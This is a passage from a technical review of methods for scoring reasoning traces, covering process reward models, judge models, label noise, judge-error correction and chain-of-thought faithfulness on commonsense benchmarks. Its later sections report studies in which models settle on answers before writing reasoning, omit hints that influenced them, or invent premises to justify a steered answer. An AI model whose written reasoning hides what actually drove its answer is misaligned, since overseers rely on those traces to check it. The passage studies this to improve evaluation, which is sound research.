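Besides setting a threshold, an evaluator can *calibrate* the scores, adjusting them so that about 80% of steps scored 0.8 are good. Most work on calibrating PRMs uses mathematics and defines a good step by the chance of reaching the right answer from it. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that PRMs consistently overestimate that chance, especially for traces by weaker models, and that recalibration removed most of the bias. ReTraceQA's traces also come from small models, so PRMs may overestimate it there too. An evaluator who wants to know whether commonsense reasoning steps are correct should calibrate against human step labels instead of rollouts.

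Simple recalibration that raises or lowers all scores keeps them in the same order, so it can't help when a PRM scores a false step above a sound one. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) use a more flexible method that also draws on the PRM's internal state. They report substantial improvements in calibration for PRMs that already rank traces reliably.

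A threshold can also be applied to judge models if the prompt asks how confident they are that a trace contains an error. Yeadon and colleagues measured how often a judge was more confident of an error in a flawed trace than in a sound one. The figure was 90% for Fable 5, so a threshold on its confidence would be useful. It was 47%, slightly worse than chance, for the judge that flagged almost everything, so no threshold would make that judge reliable.

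## Adapting a scorer with new training data, machine-made labels and evidence

Recalibrating a PRM can't add missing knowledge, such as the fact that pale seats stay cooler in the sun. That requires new training data or a way to look facts up. Researchers have tried both, mostly on exam and encyclopedic questions, and some of their methods suit everyday questions much better than others.

### How Zeng and colleagues trained VersaPRM

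To train VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues started from MMLU-Pro, whose college-level questions cover 14 subjects. They worked in three stages:

1. They sampled up to 500 questions per subject, 5,750 in all, and kept them separate from the test questions.
2. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 traces for each question. The researchers dropped traces that ran too long or had no readable answer, which left 84,098.
3. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, read each trace with the official answer and the definitions of GOOD, OK and BAD steps. It labelled each trace only as far as the first BAD step.

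The labelling model found no error in 36,935 traces and an error in 47,163. Each flawed trace contributes exactly one incorrect step, so fewer than 10% of the 487,380 labelled steps are incorrect.

Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama PRM already trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Starting from an ordinary Llama model worked about as well outside mathematics but less well within it. Starting from a PRM based on a Qwen mathematics model gave worse results, which they attribute to that model's weaker general knowledge. A base model with broad knowledge is therefore probably a better choice for adapting a PRM to everyday questions.

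To check the labels, the researchers read one passed trace and two flagged traces for each of 30 questions. They agreed with 83% of the passes and 70% of the flags. If those rates hold for the whole dataset, about 20,000 of the 84,098 traces have a wrong label. The rates are rough because they come from only 90 traces.

The labelling model did far worse with a simpler prompt that left out both the step definitions and the official answer. Its agreement with the researchers fell from 83% to 7% on the traces it had originally passed, and from 70% to 62% on those it had originally flagged. A model that flags nearly everything would produce this pattern. Zeng and colleagues removed the definitions and the answer together, so the test doesn't show which mattered more.

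Relying on the official answer is risky for everyday questions. Under the definitions, a step is BAD if it contradicts that answer, so a wrong answer key produces wrong step labels. Anyone using this method for CommonsenseQA should screen the questions first, as Molfese and colleagues did.

Zeng and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 70B rewrite correct steps to include faults such as a false fact or an unwarranted assumption, which added 73,829 incorrect steps. Training on them brought no significant improvement overall.

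### VersaPRM's gains by subject

The main test was *weighted majority voting*, in which each trace counts as a vote for its answer, weighted by its lowest step score. Suppose three traces end in B, with lowest step scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two end in C, with 0.9 and 0.8. An ordinary vote picks B, but the weighted vote picks C by 1.7 to 0.7.

The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary majority vote over 16 traces and how many percentage points each PRM added to it.

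| Subject | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 | +7.5 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 | +4.6 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 | +7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 | +4.3 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | −0.1 | +0.7 | +2.9 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
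| All 14 subjects | 57.2% | +0.5 | +1.0 | +4.1 |

The two mathematics PRMs help in mathematics, physics and chemistry but hardly at all elsewhere. VersaPRM's largest gain is in law, at 7.9 points, compared with at most 1.3 for the mathematics PRMs. (The paper's abstract attributes the 1.3 to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, but its detailed results list it under Math-Shepherd.) VersaPRM's smallest gain is in history, for which the training set had only 81 questions. Lack of data can't fully explain the small gains, since economics had 500 questions and gained only 2.3 points.

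VersaPRM could have done well only because it was trained on data in MMLU-Pro's format. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM on the mathematics traces alone and another on an equally large random sample from all the subjects. The second PRM did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so the variety of subjects does help.

The gains are still in choosing answers to exam questions. VersaPRM locates errors on LSR-Ben better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B does but far worse than the best judges, and none of its training subjects is everyday reasoning.

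### Rollouts that guess the answer

Rollouts need no labelling model, but under Math-Shepherd's hard labels a single success is enough to pass a step. On a numerical question, a completer that has gone wrong will seldom hit the right number by luck, but on a multiple-choice question it often will. Suppose a flawed prefix leaves the completer guessing uniformly among $m$ options. With $n$ rollouts, the chance that the flawed step gets a "correct" label is

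$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^n$$

With eight rollouts, the results are:

| Question set | Options | Chance that the flawed step passes |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 2 | 99.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 90.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 83.2% |
| QASC | 8 | 65.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 57.0% |

Extra rollouts make this worse. With 16, the figure for five options rises to 97.2%.

Uniform guessing is a simplification. The flawed upholstery trace contains the false claim that ecru reflects little heat, so most completions would probably reject ecru, and rollouts might catch the error. Rollouts would be much worse at catching a false remark that has little bearing on the answer. In Lian and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B got most of the easier CommonsenseQA questions right without writing out its reasoning. A completer like that may reach the official answer regardless of the prefix.

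A stricter rule also rejects many sound steps. If at least seven of eight rollouts must succeed, a flawed step on a yes-or-no question passes by guessing only 3.5% of the time, but a sound step from which the completer succeeds 80% of the time passes only about half the time.

Another option is to correct the soft label for guessing. If $s$ is the share of rollouts that succeed, the corrected label is

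$$g = \frac{ms - 1}{m - 1}$$

On a yes-or-no question, four successes in eight rollouts give a score of 0, and six give 0.5. Eight rollouts are too few for this to work well, because pure guessing yields six or more successes about 14% of the time. Hiding the options would remove most of the guessing, but a program would then have to decide whether answers such as "cream" and "ecru" match, and many everyday questions have a best answer only among the options listed.

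Zhang and colleagues reduced the noise in mathematics labels by combining rollouts with a judge model. They kept a trace only if both methods put the first error in the same place, which left about 40% of their 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on this smaller set located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. The filter would be less useful for multiple-choice questions, where rollouts mark so many flawed steps as correct that it would discard most flawed traces and keep mainly those whose errors lead to a wrong answer. A PRM trained on the remaining traces would have few examples of process errors to learn from.

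### Labels from a reference solution

*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2026) uses a worked reference solution as well as the official answer. A language model reads the question, the reference solution and the trace, and labels the whole trace in one pass. For each step, it lists the related parts of all three, explains its judgement and marks the step correct or incorrect.

A step can match several reference steps, or match one reference step only in combination with another step of the trace. This flexibility would help with the regrouped tree that EntailmentBank's metric scored at 0%, where the model took two steps to combine facts that the reference combined in one. In Rizvi and colleagues' hand-labelled mathematics examples, about 20% of steps needed such a match.

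On those examples, 30 from GSM8K and 56 from MATH, *SPARE*'s labels were about as accurate as rollout labels (87.5% against 87.3% on GSM8K, and 76.2% against 76.4% on MATH). On MATH, they took less than half as many tokens to produce. The two methods make different mistakes. For steps that match a single reference step, *SPARE* found 70% of the incorrect ones and was right 83% of the time when it marked a step incorrect. Rollouts found 85% of the incorrect steps but marked a third of the correct ones incorrect.

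Rizvi and colleagues trained PRMs on these labels and tested them beyond mathematics. On SpaRP, a set of spatial questions, best-of-20 accuracy was 43.7% with the *SPARE* PRM and 41.7% with an ORM. On MuSiQue, where each answer combines facts from several documents, the best figures were 34.9% with the PRM and 34.8% with the ORM. The gain on SpaRP is modest, and the gain on MuSiQue is too small to matter in practice.

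Although Rizvi and colleagues stress that they used far less training data than their rivals, their PRMs were poor at locating errors. On three parts of ProcessBench, the PRMs accepted 82% to 92% of correct traces but located only 3% to 16% of first errors.

Reference-guided labelling also needs good references, and an everyday question can have several. Suppose the reference for the upholstery question is the physics derivation, but the trace relies on memories of hot cars. Most of the trace's steps would match nothing in the reference, and the labelling model would have to judge them from its own knowledge. Rizvi and colleagues intend their method to accept alternative routes to an answer, but they checked label accuracy only on mathematics. StrategyQA's question lists and EntailmentBank's trees would be natural references for testing the method on other material.

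### Step scores learned from whole-trace labels

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM without any step labels. It starts from the idea that a trace is wrong if any of its steps is wrong. After each step $t$, the PRM estimates the probability $p_t$ that the trace so far contains an error. Training combines these estimates into one figure for the whole trace and compares it with the trace's label.

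The obvious way to combine them is to take the highest. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the PRM soon gave almost every step a probability near zero and waited until the last step to report an error. It had turned into an ORM. They therefore used a weighted average in which steps with higher error estimates count for more:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{K} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

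The setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly the highest estimates dominate. For three steps with estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the combined figure is 0.87 when $\alpha$ is 0.2 and 0.54 when $\alpha$ is 1, compared with 0.40 for a plain average. Every step keeps some weight, so the PRM also gets a training signal from the early ones.

Jia and colleagues tested the method mainly on mathematics, but they also tried it on VersaPRM's MMLU-Pro traces, where it reached a first-error F1 of 46.01%, compared with 49.45% for the same base model trained on step labels. Both PRMs located about 76% of first errors but accepted only about a third of the error-free traces. They were therefore very strict, whereas mathematics PRMs are lenient on ReTraceQA.

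This result doesn't show that an answer key is enough, because the whole-trace labels came from the machine-made step labels. A trace counted as wrong if the labelling model had flagged any step. Labels based on final answers would have marked every process error as correct. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Jia and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct traces with flawed ones that were still labelled correct, and F1 fell only from 64.3% to 62.0%. The method may therefore tolerate some process errors, though nobody has measured this on everyday traces.

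The method still needs some step labels, because the researchers chose $\alpha$ in both settings by checking how well the PRM located labelled errors. The best value was 0.03 on the MMLU-Pro traces but 1.0 in the main mathematics tests, so everyday questions would need a few hundred human-labelled traces of their own. Asking people only whether a trace contains an error could make the rest of the labelling cheaper. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics pilot, annotators agreed on that question about twice as often as on the exact first error.

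### The case for scoring whole traces

If step labels are so hard to get right, it may be better to do without step scores. Lee and colleagues make the strongest case for this. They trained four reward models on VersaPRM's questions and traces: a *discriminative* ORM and PRM, which output a score directly, and a *generative* ORM and PRM, which write out their checks first. The table shows how often each model picked a right answer from 16 traces by Llama 3.1 8B.

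| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.3% |
| Majority vote | 57.2% |
| Generative PRM | 64.3% |
| Discriminative ORM | 65.4% |
| Discriminative PRM | 65.6% |
| Generative ORM | 70.0% |
| Perfect choice | 86.1% |

The generative ORM was also the best overall on traces from four other models, and it kept its lead when Lee and colleagues built the scorers on two other base models. On medical and legal exam questions, it beat the generative PRM on one model's traces and roughly tied with it on another's. Its main drawback is that it is slow, taking about 0.057 seconds per trace, over 100 times as long as the discriminative models.

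ORMs use the reasoning rather than only checking whether the final answer looks familiar. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps in mathematics solutions with steps from other traces, the ORMs did much worse.

Lee and colleagues blame the PRMs' results partly on the length of traces. If a PRM wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and its mistakes are independent, it passes $0.95^8$, or 66%, of sound eight-step traces, but only 36% of sound 20-step traces. An ORM makes one judgement however long the trace is. For a PRM that multiplies its step scores, Lee and colleagues prove that the error grows with the number of steps $K$:

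$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2w\rho)\,K$$

Here $\Delta$ is the error in the logarithm of the trace's score, and $\sigma^2$ is the least average variance of the step errors. Errors can be correlated only within $w$ steps of each other, and $\rho$ limits how far they can cancel out. The bound matters only if $\sigma^2$ is greater than $2w\rho$, which means that errors accumulate unless nearby ones largely cancel out.

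The proof is less decisive than it looks. The matching result for ORMs, that their error is bounded regardless of length, follows almost directly from assuming that the variance of their error is bounded in the same way. The proof also assumes that a correct final step means every earlier step was correct, which rules out process errors. A PRM's mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. If it tends to mark down a particular writing style, its false alarms will cluster in a few traces, and more of the other traces will pass than if the mistakes were independent.

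The measurements support the argument more strongly for the generative PRM than for the discriminative one. Across the 14 subjects, the generative PRM's advantage over majority voting shrank as traces got longer (correlation −0.61), while the discriminative PRM's advantage was almost uncorrelated with length (−0.06). Traces in ReTraceQA average only seven or eight steps, so length should do less harm there than in long technical solutions. Lee and colleagues recommend a discriminative PRM when traces are short, labels are clean and speed matters.

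The PRMs in this comparison lacked clean labels. Their step labels came from VersaPRM's labelling model, whose verdicts matched the researchers' on only about three quarters of traces. The ORMs learned from whether the final answer was correct, which a program can check exactly on a multiple-choice exam. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human step labels in a mathematics experiment, the discriminative PRM proved very sensitive to the noise. The comparison therefore shows that answer labels beat noisy step labels, but not how the PRMs would have done with clean ones. Lee and colleagues also relabelled the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash for the generative PRM, and its performance did not improve, but those labels were machine-made too.

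The comparison measures how well scorers choose answers rather than how well they locate errors, which is a larger problem for an evaluator. The generative ORM's training even rewards it for accepting a flawed trace that reaches the right answer.

### Traces that correct themselves

Lee and colleagues also object that PRMs can't reward a model for correcting itself. They found that the PRMs did particularly badly on what they call "aha" traces, and that a larger base model made the PRMs worse.

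These traces made up 15.3% of ProcessBench, but the definition covers every process error, whether or not the model corrected itself. The pens solution that ends with "12 ÷ 3 = 5" would qualify, although the model never corrected its mistake. Lee and colleagues also scored the PRMs on whether they accepted these traces. In the first-error task, rejecting the pens solution and naming line 2 would be the correct response, so part of the PRMs' apparent failure is correct behavior under step-level evaluation.

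Real self-correction is still a problem. Suppose a model answers the ice cream question like this:

1. The bowl is in the shade, so the ice cream will stay frozen.
2. But the question doesn't mention shade, and warm air would melt it anyway.
3. It will have melted by two o'clock.

The first error is step 1 if the rule counts withdrawn claims, but there is no error if it counts only claims the model has not withdrawn by the end. A scorer has to follow the same rule as the human labels, or it will be marked wrong for using a different one.

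A scorer that is given only the steps up to the current one can't apply the second rule, because it judges step 1 before the correction appears. The scorer in *GPRM* reads the whole trace, along with its own earlier verdicts, before judging each step. Including the later steps cut the share of cases in which it misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because it stopped penalising detours that later reasoning corrected. The researchers trained it on mathematics, but it also transferred to records of AI agents' work. On simulated household tasks, its 14-billion-parameter version located the earliest error in 46% of cases, compared with 35% for the best GPT-4.1-based method.

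Jia and colleagues propose, as a possible extension they did not test, removing withdrawn claims before scoring. In the ice cream trace, the PRM would first score step 1. After step 2, it would score a version of the trace without the claim about shade. A fall in the estimated chance of error would show that step 2 improved the reasoning.

Either approach needs care with everyday reasoning. A model that recommends the ecru seat and then takes the underground garage into account has made no mistake, but the claim about shade was an unsupported assumption from the start. An evaluator measuring how often models make and repair mistakes should label these two cases differently.

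### Looking up the facts

Retrieval can supplement the knowledge a scorer gets from its base model and training labels by supplying a source for each step. *PRO-Step* (2026) argues that in systems that search for documents as they reason, a scorer has to check both that a step is logical and that the retrieved passages support it. It adds that VersaPRM doesn't address how these two conditions depend on each other.

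Other systems connect evidence to scoring in different ways:

- *Graph-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) searches a knowledge graph, a network of facts, for each step. A language model refines what the search returns before judging whether the step is correct.
- *ReARTeR* (2025) samples several possible next steps and has a PRM score them. If even the best one scores badly, a second model explains why, and the system revises the step.
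- *FaithMed* (2026) scores steps in medical reasoning for faithfulness to the available evidence. It applies only the criteria relevant to each step and compares steps taken in similar situations with similar evidence.

All of these systems use the scores to train or steer a model, so better answers alone would not prove that the systems locate errors well. A step can also be faithful to the evidence but false, if it accurately repeats a passage that is wrong.

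*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) has the simplest scoring rule. A language model compares each sentence with the evidence and scores it +1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The 0 score means that the model doesn't have to treat every unsupported statement as false, and it also covers filler such as "Wait".

This rule would work well for the date steps in a StrategyQA trace about Aristotle and laptops, but badly for the original ice cream trace, in which the model says that a bowl melts in about half an hour on a warm day. The pointless sentence about milk and sugar would be the most likely to earn +1, because an encyclopedia would contain that information. The half-hour claim would probably get 0, and so might a false claim that the bowl stays firm for three hours, if no passage contradicts it. Steps scored 0 would then include true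 everyday knowledge, falsehoods and filler.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Better search can shrink that mixed group but not eliminate it, because much everyday knowledge is never written down. People may also write about exceptions more often than the rule. A passage about an ice cream that survived a heatwave is weak evidence of what usually happens. Retrieval also can't establish how typical a generalisation has to be, or whether readers would supply a missing premise.

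Knowledge graphs such as ConceptNet store everyday facts, but they are a poor way to check reasoning on CommonsenseQA. Several options for each question come from the same ConceptNet relation, so the graph supports wrong options as well as the right one. A trace could pass every factual check and still argue for an option that isn't the best fit.

An evaluator can use retrieval to check steps that depend on a specific fact, such as a date or a population. A strong judge model can first label the steps that have no evidence, and people can then check a sample of its labels. Many of these steps will rely on the same few premises, so people can rate each premise once instead of rating every step that uses it. Each premise has to specify the situation, because people who agree that ice cream melts within two hours on a picnic table in July may not agree about a July evening in Melbourne, where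 July is winter.

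## Reporting a model's score when its reasoning is checked

A judge model can help score the models that write the traces. The simplest way is to count an answer only if it is right and the judge finds no error in its trace. Molfese and colleagues did this for the seven small models in ReTraceQA. The models wrote new traces, and o1-mini checked them with access to the official answers.

| Question set | Right answer | Right answer and accepted trace | Fall in points |
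|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 57.4% | 11.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.3% | 54.8% | 18.5 |
| QASC | 67.9% | 48.0% | 19.9 |
| StrategyQA | 61.9% | 36.2% | 25.7 |
| Published mean | 68.3% | 49.7% | 18.6 |

(The published means are slightly off. The scores of the individual models average 68.0% and 49.1%.)

Scores fall most on StrategyQA, where guessing would get half the yes-or-no questions right. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, scored 53.7% before the trace check and 20.1% after it. The check also changes the ranking, moving Qwen2.5-3B from third place to fifth and Phi-4-Mini from fifth to third.

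### How many right answers have flawed traces

The human labels in ReTraceQA show a similar pattern. Depending on the question set, 14% to 24% of traces are labeled process errors, meaning that the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed. However, Molfese and colleagues describe this range as a share of all traces in one place and as a share of flawed traces in another.

Their other results show that the first description is correct, and process errors are 24% of all traces. In StrategyQA, 271 of the 630 traces end in a wrong answer. Adding about 151 process errors (24% of 630) gives 422 flawed traces. Checking only the final answers would then catch 271 of the 422, or 64%, which is close to the 62.8% that Molfese and colleagues measured. If process errors were 24% of the flawed traces, the figure would have been 76%.

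For someone who knows only that an answer is right, the share of right answers that come with flawed traces is more useful than either of these shares. The table gives that share, calculated from the published counts, alongside the share of right answers that o1-mini rejected in the new run.

| Question set | Process errors, share of all traces | Process errors, share of right answers | Right answers rejected in the new run |
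|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3% | 24% | 17% |
| OpenBookQA | 14.7% | 26% | 25% |
| QASC | 16.6% | 31% | 29% |
| StrategyQA | 24.0% | 42% | 42% |

Across the whole benchmark, about 30% of right answers have flawed traces, close to the 31% in ProcessBench. The two benchmarks use different models and select their traces differently, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

The last two columns agree well except on CommonsenseQA. The agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show that o1-mini rejected the right traces, because a judge that wrongly rejects some sound traces and wrongly accepts an equal number of flawed ones still gets the total right.

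### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a share $t$ of a model's traces is sound. The judge accepts a share $a$ of the sound traces and a share $b$ of the flawed ones. The share it accepts overall is

$$p = a\,t + b\,(1-t)$$

Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{p-b}{a-b}$$

When given the official answers, o1-mini accepted about 82% of the sound traces in ReTraceQA and 10% of the flawed ones. At these rates, an observed score of 49.7% implies that (0.497 − 0.10) / (0.82 − 0.10), or about 55%, of the traces were sound. On this estimate, about 5 of the 19 points lost came from the judge's errors.

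Rogan and Gladen proposed the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also show that the raw score is too high when $t$ is below $b/(1-a+b)$ and too low when it is above. For o1-mini this threshold is about 36%, so the raw scores are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. They also shrink the differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.

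The judge's error rates vary between question sets, so the correction does too.

| Question set | Sound traces accepted | Flawed traces accepted | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 82.6% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 60% |
| OpenBookQA | 84.7% | 5.7% | 54.8% | 62% |
| QASC | 77.2% | 8.5% | 48.0% | 57% |
| StrategyQA | 84.5% | 7.9% | 36.2% | 37% |

On StrategyQA, the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out, so correcting for them hardly changes the score. They are therefore unlikely to explain its large fall. The case for using the judge is weakest on CommonsenseQA, where o1-mini classified human-labelled traces as sound or flawed with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for checking only the final answer.

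### Error rates that don't carry over

The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new traces as on the benchmark. The rates differed for Qwen2.5-7B's CommonsenseQA traces. The model answered 82.4% of the questions correctly, and o1-mini accepted its traces for 78.5% of the questions, or 95% of those answered correctly. On the benchmark, o1-mini had accepted only 82.6% of the sound CommonsenseQA traces. The formula therefore gives a corrected score of 94%, but the score can't exceed 82.4% because a trace counts only if its answer is right.

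One likely reason is that Molfese and colleagues balanced the benchmark by model and by final answer. In a fresh run, more of the right answers come from the stronger models, whose traces may be easier for a judge to accept.

Balancing also affects $b$. A judge that sees the official answer can easily reject traces with wrong answers, so most of its misses are probably process errors. Process errors make up about 31% of the flawed traces in the benchmark. If o1-mini missed only process errors, it accepted about a third of them. On a set where process errors made up 60% of the flawed traces, $b$ would rise from 0.10 to about 0.19, and an observed score of 49.7% would imply that 49% of traces were sound, instead of 55%.

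The questions also differ, because the new run seems to have included faulty ones that annotators removed from the benchmark. The new run's OpenBookQA scores are all multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with all 500 original questions.

By contrast, if right answers in the new run had flawed traces as often as the human-labelled ones did, only about 47% of the new traces would be sound. That estimate is probably too low, because smaller models make more process errors and the balancing gave them extra weight. The safest reading is that about half of the answers had a sound trace, give or take several percentage points.

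Comparing models is riskier than scoring one, because a judge may be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses $a - b$ to measure how well a judge separates right from wrong, and checks whether it stays the same from model to model. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, one judge's $a - b$ was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using the same error rates for two such models can make the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one. In one of Fiedler's biology comparisons, the correction favored the wrong model with high confidence. The new order of Phi-4-Mini and Qwen2.5-3B may be wrong for the same reason, since they are 5 points apart after the trace check and o1-mini may be stricter with one of them.

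An evaluator should therefore have people label some fresh traces from each model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show how the number of labels limits precision. With $n$ judged traces, and with $m_1$ sound and $m_0$ flawed traces labelled by people, the standard error of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{a-b}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{t^2\,a(1-a)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-t)^2\,b(1-b)}{m_0}}$$

With o1-mini's error rates and 100 labelled traces of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, no matter how many traces the judge evaluates. With 25 of each kind, it is about 14 points. Labels are most useful on traces with right answers, because the answer key already identifies those with wrong answers.

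### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A model may reach an answer before it writes anything and then produce a justification, so a flaw in the trace may not be a flaw in how it reached that answer.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for this in five small models, including the three Qwen2.5 models in ReTraceQA. They used tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Just before each model began its trace, they used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict the final answer. On questions about acceptable social behaviour, the probe scored a random "yes" case above a random "no" case over 99% of the time. On logical deduction, the figure was only 69% to 88%. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on deduction, so the models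 probably worked out some of those answers as they wrote.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' activations towards the opposite answer. Sometimes a model invented a premise to support its new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and sometimes it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. ReTraceQA's annotators would label the first a hallucination and the second a reasoning error, but in both cases the intervention caused the wrong answer and the model only used the bad step to justify it. Such interventions don't show how often models do this on their own.

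Larger models show a similar split between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that on general-knowledge questions, a probe could read DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before its trace showed any sign of an answer. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became clear in the probe and the trace at about the same time. On the same general-knowledge questions, smaller models settled on their answers later than DeepSeek-R1 did. A trace therefore seems to matter most when the model can't answer without it, which may happen more often with small models.

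There is also good evidence that written steps express knowledge a model uses. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tested reasoning traces from small models, including some on OpenBookQA and StrategyQA questions. They altered each model's parameters to erase the content of one step, then asked the question again without letting it write a trace. The answer often changed. When the answer stays the same, the test shows little, because the model may have another way to reach it.

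Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used this method to question a popular test of traces. The test slips a hint into the question, such as a professor's opinion, and fails the trace if the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. At least 80% of the traces failed. Yet at least half of the failing Llama 3.2 3B traces that Zaman and Srivastava could test further contained a step whose erasure changed the answer. They argue that a trace can leave out an influence and still reflect part of the model's reasoning. This point is especially fair for everyday reasoning, where any readable trace leaves out a great deal.

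The two sets of findings are compatible, because a step can express something the model relies on even if the model chose its answer before writing the step. But reading the trace is a poor way to identify those steps. Tutek and colleagues found that the steps whose erasure mattered were not the ones people considered plausible as explanations. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step in a mathematical trace changed the chance of reaching the model's final answer. Of two similar remarks about checking for a mistake, one changed nothing and the other raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Judge models could only partly identify the influential steps. Training improved them a lot on traces with wrong answers but much less on traces with right answers, which are the ones that matter for process errors.

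A trace-checked score is best described as a measure of the justifications a model gives. This measure is useful because people read these justifications and may act on them. In ReTraceQA, nearly a fifth of all answers were correct but had justifications that o1-mini rejected. This doesn't show that the models guessed those answers.

### Repeated tries and close variants

Another way to check the reasoning behind a right answer is to ask reworded versions of the question, which requires an answer key but no step labels. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. A variant might rename the people or rearrange a picture, and its answer can differ from the original's.

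Each model answered every question six times. If $c$ of the six answers are right, the chance that four picked at random are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

The family's score is the product of this figure for each of its four questions, which is the chance of getting all 16 answers right. The measure is harsh because one wrong answer among a family's 24 cuts its score from 100% to 33%.

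The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but their family scores averaged 86%. If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, that average would have been about 61%. The models did better because their failures clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed all six times, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right.

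These figures don't show how reliable models are at everyday reasoning in general. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. More than half of the questions include an image, and mistakes in reading images account for 73% of the wrong answers. Only four families specifically test commonsense and physical reasoning. There is also no human figure comparable to the 86%, because each person answered a question once and saw no variants.

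The method is still useful for everyday questions because it detects lucky guesses. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time on one try, but it will be right on all four tries only one time in 16. The method can also expose memorised answers. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved a familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading what the question said.

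Repeated tries don't reveal a consistent mistake that never affects the answer. Suppose a model's reasoning always includes the claim that ice cream melts in ten seconds. The model will still correctly answer every version of the question about Sam's picnic in which the bowl stands outside for two hours. A trace check would catch the false figure. The table compares the two checks on typical cases.

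| What the model does | Trace check | Repeated tries and variants |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses right and gives a bad reason | Fails | Probably fails |
| Always relies on the same harmless false fact | Fails | Passes |
| Reasons soundly this time but gets a variant wrong | Passes | Fails |
| Recalls the answer and then justifies it well | Passes | Passes |

Better variants can narrow the gap in the second row. For example, asking whether the ice cream will still be frozen after one minute would expose a model whose reasoning assumes that it melts in ten seconds. An evaluator has to know which false assumptions to look for before writing such a variant, and can find them by checking the traces for a small sample.

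Neither check can detect when a model chose its answer first and justified it afterward. A good justification may be all a user needs, but the evaluator can't claim to have observed how the model reached its answer.

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) combines repeated sampling with trace checking. Pathak, Chen and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question from nine models on six question sets, including CommonsenseQA. They kept the 10% of traces in which the model was most confident, measured by the probabilities it gave to its own words. GPT-4o-mini then rated a sample of those traces for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. The most accurate model ranked seventh on the resulting score, and the eighth most accurate ranked second.

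Such a score describes the traces a confidence-based system would probably show its users. It doesn't measure the share of traces that are sound, or consistency, since a model can be confident on one try and wrong on the next. The ratings are also fairly coarse. GPT-4o-mini, which was given the official answers, came within one point of human raters on a five-point scale 78% of the time.

### What to state in a report

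A trace-checked score means little without the choices behind it. A report should give the plain answer accuracy next to it, along with these details:

- *The step rule.* This includes how the evaluator split the traces, and whether unverified and withdrawn claims count as errors.
- *The judge.* Readers need the exact model version, the prompt and the reasoning setting, since each can change the verdicts.
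- *Access to official answers.* If the judge saw them, the report should say who had checked them, and give the results for right-answer traces separately.
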